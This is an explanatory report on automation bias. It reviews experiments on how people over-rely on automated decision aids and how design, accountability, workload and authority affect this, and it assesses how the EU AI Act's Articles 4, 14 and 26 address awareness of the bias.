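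The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults, 7 of those whose aid also listed actions, and 5 of those whose aid carried them out. These differences were not significant. Only 1 of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the aid probably caused most of the errors in the other groups. The experimenters had warned every student with an aid to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

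Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference between the aids. Time pressure might also explain the conflict with the icing experiment, because a pilot on approach has little time to question a command, while the students had time to open more than 90% of the readings they needed. Either way, withholding the recommended action did not protect people who had already accepted a wrong diagnosis.

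Opening more readings might not have helped many of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, because 11 of them had already opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. An interface that forces people to open the evidence would therefore leave some of these errors uncorrected.

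The most automated aid affected how people checked. Students using it ordered repairs after about 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for the other two aids, and they skipped more steps when a check was complicated. But Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people with the most automated aid spent more time checking. That aid waited a fixed time before acting so that the person could veto the action. Approving quickly saved no time, which may be why people used the wait to check.

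### The effort of checking and correcting

A little extra effort can make people check less, even when they know they should check. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis required looking at two readings. This fell to 93.1% for three or four readings, and to 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and observe the effect. The declines are modest, but these were trained students in a laboratory with no other cases waiting.

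Correcting an output takes effort too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Participants saw tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and decided whether the figure was correct. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

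People who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to mark errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% compared with 66%), and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. This would be dangerous in prescribing software, where a missed error could kill someone, but it might be welcome in a task where users reject too much correct output.

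The effort a correction takes should therefore depend on the balance of errors the task can tolerate. One way to avoid favouring agreement is to make accepting and correcting equally laborious, for instance by asking people to type the figure they found in the table either way. Beck and colleagues did not test this. Like deciding first, it would lose much of the time the aid saves.

Making corrections easy cannot help people who don't recognise the error. Participants caught 82% of simple misprints and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and an easier way to make corrections would not have helped with most of the 69% they missed.

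### Whether design replaces awareness

Showing the system's confidence and having users decide before they see its output both work largely by alerting users to a possible error in a specific case while they can still act on it. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt showed that good timing is not enough. A useful signal also has to single out the outputs more likely to be wrong. A user's own answer can do this when it differs from the system's, provided the user's answer is reasonably reliable.

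Other design changes do not depend on making the user suspicious. With a fixed waiting period, users save no time by approving quickly, and requiring the same effort to accept or reject an output means they save no effort by agreeing. These changes could influence users who have never heard of automation bias, as well as those who know about it but are tired at the end of a shift.

General awareness may still determine how well a design works. A doctor who sees an orange light has to know that some doubt remains, even if the models rated the recommendation as better than ChatGPT's average. Someone who treats deciding first as a formality can type a careless answer just to reveal the advice. People who understand why the designer added these steps may take them more seriously.

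The experiments cannot show whether this understanding is necessary, because most of the participants already had some general awareness. The doctors in the traffic-light trial had AI training, McGuirl and Sarter's pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and Everett and colleagues reminded their doctors that the AI's output could contain errors. A fairer test would warn some participants about automation bias and not others, then compare similar people with and without a confidence signal in each group. If the signal helped both groups equally, the warning would not be necessary. If it helped only the warned group, awareness would be essential to the technical measure, though not enough alone.

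## How accountability, workload and authority affect reliance

A traffic-light indicator beside a doubtful recommendation helps only if the doctor has a reason to look into it, the time to do so, and the authority to decide differently. The doctor's employer largely controls these conditions because it decides who answers for errors, how many cases each person handles, and what happens to someone who overrules the software.

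### Answering for the decision

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else, could reduce automation bias by countering the feeling that part of the job belongs to the aid. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with 181 non-pilots, using a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's other experiments. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who had to answer for their speed, or for how well they kept the moving target centred, did not benefit.

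The fall in omission errors is notable because none of bias training, the "Verify" prompt or a second person had significantly reduced them on a similar task. One possible reason is that people who are accountable for their overall performance are also accountable for what they miss when the aid gives no alert.

The experiment also suggests that people put more effort into whatever they are held accountable for. A hospital might tell its radiologists that they are responsible for every diagnosis, but at monthly reviews discuss only how many scans they read. The radiologists could reasonably conclude that speed matters more than accuracy.

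A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable. Accountability seems to have offset the aid's lower reliability, although an experiment this small could easily miss a remaining difference.

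The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. In the study with the false fire alert, pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but imposing accountability had no significant effect. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit and also found less bias among those who felt accountable.

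These findings about felt accountability are only correlations, because pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, and a pilot who had checked carefully might also be more willing to claim responsibility for the result. Mosier and colleagues also found the pattern in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

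Students and pilots may have responded differently because pilots were already accountable for their errors. An airline pilot answers to an employer, a regulator and the passengers, so an experimenter who demands an explanation adds little pressure. The same demand adds a lot of pressure for a student in a laboratory, who normally answers to nobody for a missed gauge. If this is right, more accountability would help least in the professions where errors are most serious. But the pilot experiment may also have been unable to detect a modest effect.

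It is unclear how well the laboratory results apply to ordinary work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, and noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. In earlier research, the experimenter was present as an authority figure, whereas a manager is rarely present for every decision.

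Wilkins ran an experiment without an authority figure present. The 40 participants played a computer simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on 3 of 11 measures, all three about sharing resources and scoring points. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The experiment suggests that accountability can change behaviour without supervision, but it did not measure automation bias.

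### When more pressure does not help

Paying people to be accurate may not have the same effect as holding them accountable. Beck and colleagues promised half of the participants in their annotation experiment a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but participants may also have been trying hard already. In that case, a larger bonus would not have helped them spot errors they did not understand.

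Higher stakes may even increase reliance on wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong. Longer deliberation was generally associated with better resistance to wrong advice, but this association seemed to weaken when the stakes were high. These were trends, so the evidence is weak, but they fit the idea that worried people look for support and the AI's recommendation is the nearest available.

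Accountability can also give people a reason to follow an aid they doubt. Suppose a benefits officer thinks a fraud alert is 60% likely to be wrong. The officer's manager investigates whenever someone dismisses an alert that turns out to be correct, but nobody reviews cases where an officer acted on a false one. Acting on the alert is safer for the officer, though not for the claimant. A warning about automation bias might raise the officer's doubt from 60% to 70%, but acting on the alert would still be safer for the officer. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use software they doubted seem to have had a similar incentive.

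The manager could remove this imbalance by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those where the officer followed the alert. This would resemble the accountability for accuracy that worked in the student experiment. However, none of these experiments compared random review with reviewing only the decisions that went against the aid.

### Time pressure

Accountability gives people a motive to check an aid's advice, but they also need time. The studies mentioned earlier had mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance, possibly because consulting an aid also takes time. A hurried person may accept advice without checking it if it is already on the screen, but ignore it if reading it takes longer than deciding alone.

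In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, the experts judged half of the 20 images under a 10-second countdown. The table shows the results with and without the countdown. Reliance is a version of the weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate completely.

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
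| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements abandoned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown made experts rely on the AI slightly more, a statistically significant difference. The AI helped them on average and may have softened the effect of the time pressure. Experts abandoned 19 judgements in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the countdown on how often they did so.

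The larger errors under time pressure could also be due to chance. If we treat the cases as independent, the standard deviations imply a standard error of about 6 points for the 8-point difference. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. A pathologist with a backlog can choose which slides to hurry, which the participants could not do.

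More time does not guarantee better checks. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After controlling for other factors, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones.

### How many outputs one person can check

Some workloads make thorough checking impossible, however motivated the person is. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to extract figures from 1,200 claims a day, and one employee has six hours to review them, or 18 seconds per claim. Beck and colleagues' participants, who checked figures extracted from documents, spent an average of 48 seconds on each table once they had some practice, and still made many mistakes.

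| Time per check | Checks in six hours | Share of 1,200 claims | Employees needed to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 1,200 | 100% | 1 |
| 48 seconds | 450 | 37.5% | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 15% | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 6% | 17 |

If 5% of the figures are wrong, there are 60 errors a day. An employee who needs two minutes per check and chooses claims at random would examine about 9 of these errors and, if they judged 80% of them correctly, catch about 7. Teaching this employee about automation bias could improve their choice of claims or the quality of their checks, but it could not give them time for more checks.

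The company could hire six more people, and the team would then catch about 48 errors. Or it could add the confidence signal from the earlier invented example, which flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. The signal would flag 162 claims, few enough for one employee to check, and that employee would catch about 38 errors. Better design can therefore replace some staff, but only if the signal is good and the company leaves the employee enough time to check what it flags.

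Real workloads can be worse. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a medical review, mentions that intensive-care staff may face more than 1,000 alarms per shift. One person dealing with 1,000 alarms in 12 hours would have about 43 seconds for each, even if they did nothing else.

An automated aid may not free up time for checking. In Skitka's flight task, students with the aid found the work as difficult as students without it did, and they were no better at keeping the target centred. Nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected automation to give them new checking to do. One said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." These interviews recorded expectations rather than measured workloads, but they suggest that an employer who cuts staff as soon as an aid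 arrives may remove the time needed for checks.

### Patriot and AEGIS

An organisation can also influence reliance through doctrine, its standing instructions on how to use a system. CSET compares two American air-defence systems that work in similar ways, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, and can identify each target automatically or leave this to the operators. Both can also wait for a person to order an attack, or fire automatically unless a person stops them.

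The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, partly because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said that the Army's training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in using their judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also strengthened confidence in the system.

In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the Army's Patriot missile system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Keeping a person in the decision therefore added little protection. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a series of human and technical failures, including the system's operating philosophy, displays and software.

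With AEGIS, the Navy tended to rely on its crews more than on automation. Several qualified sailors help identify a target, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction.

Disaster also occurred under this approach in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. Their mistake was the opposite of automation bias, since trusting the system's output would have given them a reason to hold fire.

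The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar technology very differently, and that requiring human approval does not always prevent a wrong attack. It cannot show how much the doctrines contributed to the deaths, because CSET chose these incidents for being disasters and does not report how often crews under each doctrine correctly followed or overruled their system. The incidents also happened 15 years apart and involved different threats and crews.

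The evidence for the Navy's scepticism has another weakness. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it is not evidence of what the crew had learned. It also instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct identification signal. A crew that followed this advice and distrusted its equipment could be more likely to fire.

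### Authority to disagree

Someone who finds an error in an output also needs the power to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Awareness of automation bias contributes mainly to the second condition.

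The first condition excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that the workplace routinely ignores. They argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This implies that a reviewer who had no power to change the decision can't fairly be held accountable for it. Their analysis is conceptual, so they explain why authority should matter but don't measure how much it does.

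The British Post Office scandal shows that managers may be the people who most need to doubt a system. CSET describes how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence of errors, those who relied on the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. Training the sub-postmasters to question the figures would not have stopped the prosecutions.

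A field trial with a sample of 4,681 offers more hopeful evidence about leaving staff free to disagree with an algorithm. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection workers in the United States who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the workers could consult an algorithm that rated a child's risk of removal into foster care from 1 to 20. They discussed each report in teams of about five, led by at least one supervisor, and could disregard the score.

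The teams consulted the algorithm in at least 73% of decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among these children, although the overall rate of investigations stayed the same. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the algorithm led them to notice information it did not use, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have alone, and that requiring investigations above a certain score would not have improved the results.

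The trial shows that an organisation can give its staff full authority to disagree with an aid and still benefit from it. Every team had this authority, and only access to the algorithm was randomised, so the trial can't establish whether the authority caused the benefit. The algorithm reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it, but the agency did not assign workers to teams at random. The trial did not measure how workers responded to wrong scores, so they may have shown some automation bias even though the children did better overall.

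Formal authority may be of little use if people are afraid to exercise it. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and sorted them into three groups they described as over-trusting AI (26.8%), balanced (41.0%) and resistant (32.2%). The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts and the weakest sense of psychological safety, which is the belief that one can question decisions or admit mistakes without being punished.

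The nurses who felt least psychologically safe were the most willing to override the AI, perhaps because nurses who cannot openly question an alert dismiss it quietly instead. However, Clej and colleagues used psychological safety scores to help define the groups, so the difference in safety is partly a result of how the nurses were grouped. Across the whole sample, alert fatigue (becoming less responsive after seeing too many alerts) was the factor most strongly associated with the intention to override. A hospital that gives its nurses too many alerts could therefore lead them to reject the AI's advice too often, even if it has warned them only about relying on it too much.

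The survey recorded what nurses intended to do, not what they did. Because it took place at a single point in time, it cannot show whether alert fatigue makes nurses resist AI or whether nurses who dislike AI find its alerts more tiring. Clej and colleagues suggest that cutting unnecessary alerts and building psychological safety may help nurses use AI more safely. CSET similarly recommends that organisations regularly review their policies on automated systems. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither Clej and colleagues nor CSET tested whether following them reduces errors. Of the organisational measures discussed here, only accountability has experimental evidence of reducing automation bias, and that evidence comes from short simulations.

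## Why the EU AI Act asks for awareness and whether that is enough

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its only explicit duty about automation bias on the company that supplies the system, even though employers control many of the conditions that affect how much workers rely on it. How much this matters depends on how strictly regulators and courts interpret the duty and on what else the Act requires.

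### What the Act requires

The duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally.

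The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable these overseers to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output
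- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out. For remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, the Act prescribes a specific organisational check in which at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

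According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 does not mention automation bias or define "support", but someone with 18 seconds to check each insurance claim seems unlikely to have it.

Article 4 covers all AI systems and originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Under the new wording, nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened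 smaller ones. A literacy course could cover automation bias, but Article 4 doesn't require it to.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed both.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
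| Assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates as Article 14 |

The two duties were originally due to start applying to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private company could keep using a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 without either duty ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

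### Why the Act mentions automation bias

The legislative history explains little about why the Act asks for awareness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, traces the awareness duty to the Commission's first draft in April 2021. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names one.

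In an opinion, the European Parliament also warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. To overcome this automation bias, it wanted safe design, and human oversight based on appropriate training. This suggests at least some legislators thought awareness was not enough. However, the explanation does not appear in the final Act, so a provider could argue that the legislators agreed to require less.

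### Standards and guidance

The legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because technical standards were late. Harmonised standards turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications, and regulators presume that a provider following them meets the requirements they cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects of the standards in development.

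The German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, according to its catalogue entry. According to StandICT.eu's summary, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may offer less to an employer that buys a finished system.

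It may also be too late to change the first edition of the human oversight standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies developing the standards, announced an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the public enquiry is positive and leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they use this procedure for the human oversight draft, any proposal to strengthen its treatment of automation bias would have to wait for that version.

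The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

### The argument that awareness is not enough

Laux and Ruschemeier assume that automation bias has many causes, and that providers and deployers each control some of them. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets workloads, assigns staff and decides how to train them. The experiments support this assumption, although there is less evidence that deployers can reduce the bias than that providers can.

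Laux and Ruschemeier's next premise is that the explicit awareness duty falls only on the provider, which they attribute to the EU's tradition of regulating product safety through the maker. This is true of the wording, but they also think that deployers have an implied duty, because Article 14 should inform what counts as the "necessary" competence, training and support under Article 26. This is plausible, since an overseer who has never heard of over-reliance hardly seems competent. But employers may overlook a duty that they have to infer by reading two articles together.

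The provider chooses the oversight measures but may not know how deployers will use the system. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that the Act does not require providers and deployers to cooperate on these measures before first use. A provider might design a screen for a recruiter who reads 30 applications a day, then sell it to a company where each recruiter has 300. The Act does require providers to monitor their systems once they are on the market, so the provider could discover the mismatch later.

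Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the awareness duty as a duty to notify. A company could add a paragraph about automation bias to its manual and consider the duty met. They reject this interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never assesses its measures cannot know whether they make oversight effective.

The word "remain" is another reason to reject it, since reading a manual once is unlikely to keep anyone aware for months. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written before the Omnibus, also advises that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. But that advice concerns Article 4, and the same document confirms that Article 4 does not require employers to measure what their staff know. For a simple, low-stakes system, a notice might also be all that is "appropriate and proportionate".

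### Proving that someone was aware

The last premise is that awareness is hard to prove. *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI*, written before the Act became law, called awareness a "seemingly small requirement" that would be difficult to comply with. The standard of proof matters because a provider that breaches its duties could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

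Courts often infer a state of mind, such as intent in a criminal trial, but they can rarely infer automation bias from a single wrong decision, because the person might have made the same mistake unaided. Repeating the decision process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier consider whether a standard psychological test could help, but note that researchers still dispute how accurately a well-known test for unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour. They conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. An expert could review what the overseers had read about automation bias and check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention.

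They also suggest that automation bias, when it occurs, could itself be evidence that a provider or deployer failed to enable awareness. This is the weakest step in their argument, because Skitka's trained students knew about the bias but still followed many of the wrong directives. An inspector would therefore be wrong to treat such errors as proof that users were unaware of the bias, or to accept a training certificate as proof that they were protected from it.

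This objection strengthens their conclusion, though. If people can be aware of automation bias and still make the errors, it is more useful to ask whether the oversight works. An inspector can examine that without establishing what anyone was thinking.

### The proposed remedy

Laux and Ruschemeier want regulators to interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the likelihood of automation bias. They also propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to update their measures as the research developed. The most demanding version would require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias. A less demanding one would use a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists had verified.

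They chose standards because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely soon. Legislators did amend it a year later, but left Article 14 unchanged. Standards therefore remain the more realistic route, but because the draft focuses on providers, a reference to research might do little to change how employers organise the work.

The research is also inconsistent, for example on whether explanations do more good than harm, so a provider could cite whichever result suited its product. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to give more weight to research independent of industry, but this would not settle disagreements between independent studies. Testing the provider's own system would be more informative than reviewing the literature.

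### The case for the Act's wording

Legislators had good reasons not to prescribe a particular remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the Act's cautious wording may reflect how uncertain the science is. Suitable measures also vary between uses, since a method that works for reading scans may not work for responding to alarms. Article 14 therefore requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

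These are good reasons to leave the method open, but they don't explain the choice of awareness, which is itself a method with mixed results. A duty to show that overseers catch enough errors would leave providers just as free to choose their methods. But someone would have to decide how many errors overseers must catch, and the answer would differ between a tool that sorts job applications and one that identifies suspects.

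A stricter duty could also encourage over-rejection. If providers risked a fine when users trusted a system too much, but not when they trusted it too little, they would have a reason to make users suspicious of everything it produced. This would harm deployers, as well as people who lost a job or a loan because someone overruled a correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this risk and suggest that the legislators may have preferred some human error to letting machines decide in practice.

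The risk is real, but a duty limited to awareness does not avoid it. In the jellybean experiment, a simple disclaimer made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Whichever interpretation regulators adopt, they would need to look at both too much reliance on bad advice and too little reliance on good advice.

The best defence of the wording is that other provisions cover design and staffing. Article 14 lists awareness as one of five abilities and also mentions suitable interface tools, while Article 26 adds training, authority and support. The Act as a whole therefore does not treat awareness as a sufficient remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act limits the measures against automation bias to raising awareness, but this criticism applies more to the awareness clause than to Article 14 as a whole.

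The other provisions lack detail. They set no minimum time per case and do not specify how an employer should protect someone who overrules the system. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi note that Article 14 does not explicitly mention organisational measures. They also criticise the Act for covering only the benefits of transparency and explanations, not the risk of over-reliance.

These provisions apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system for an Annex III use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system meant only to support them. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this concern. According to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft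 Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a tool that ranks job applications remains high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for each vacancy. An AI tool ranks them and recommends 20 people, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The table compares two readings of the awareness duty in this case, one in which a notice is enough and one in which the measures have to work.

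| | A notice is enough | The measures must work |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Adds a paragraph on automation bias to the instructions | Tests whether recruiters notice known ranking errors, and changes the interface if they miss too many |
| Deployer | Passes the notice on to the recruiter | Trains the recruiter, allows time to read applications outside the top 20, and reviews a sample of decisions |
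| Evidence for an inspector | The instructions and a signed form | Test results, caseloads, training content, time spent on each application and records of overruled rankings |

Even if a notice satisfied the awareness duty, Article 26 would still require the company to assign oversight to a competent recruiter with authority to depart from the ranking. But companies may interpret this requirement loosely too. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

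The provider could test the tool with errors that are easy to verify, such as 40 applications from well-qualified people whom the tool ranks too low because it has misread a required licence. Suppose recruiters who don't see the ranking shortlist 30 of these applicants, while those who see it shortlist only 12. The ranking has then caused 18 omission errors. A paragraph in the manual is unlikely to prevent these, because nothing prompts the recruiter to open an application near the bottom of the list.

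The provider might change the interface so that recruiters also see a random selection of low-ranked applications, mixed in with the others and with their ranks hidden. If recruiters then shortlist 26 of the 40, the tool causes only 4 errors. The provider would also have to check that recruiters had not started rejecting more of the tool's good recommendations. The Act sets no threshold, so an inspector would still have to decide whether 4 in 40 was acceptable.

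A rejected applicant could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, which might lead to an inspection. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the logs showed that the recruiter opened only the top 20 applications and spent eight seconds on each, the inspector would have strong evidence of poor oversight. Two minutes on each would be much harder to interpret, because people can look at information without taking it in. A high rate of agreement with the tool would not prove poor oversight either, since the tool might be accurate. A small company may also fill only one or two posts in six months, which would leave few decisions to examine.

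Errors of fairness are harder to assess than misread licences. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised minimum. Picking one more woman would make the rates equal, so the numbers are too small to show much. EU discrimination law also relies more on context than on fixed ratios. If a recruiter accepted this shortlist, the inspector could not tell whether the recruiter had deferred to the tool or judged the result to be fair, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare the decision with.

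### Guidance on automated decisions

EU data protection law is a useful comparison because it covers the reviewer's power over a decision, not just their state of mind. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines on when human involvement means a decision is no longer solely automated. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi report that, under these guidelines, the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", and a "token gesture" is not enough.

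A recruiter who must follow the ranking would fail this test, however much they knew about automation bias. But passing it would not guarantee good oversight. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert had the authority and competence to leave it running.

The EU's Court of Justice has since held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it, even when an employee has the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and make its staff aware of automation bias, but still be making automated decisions under data protection law.
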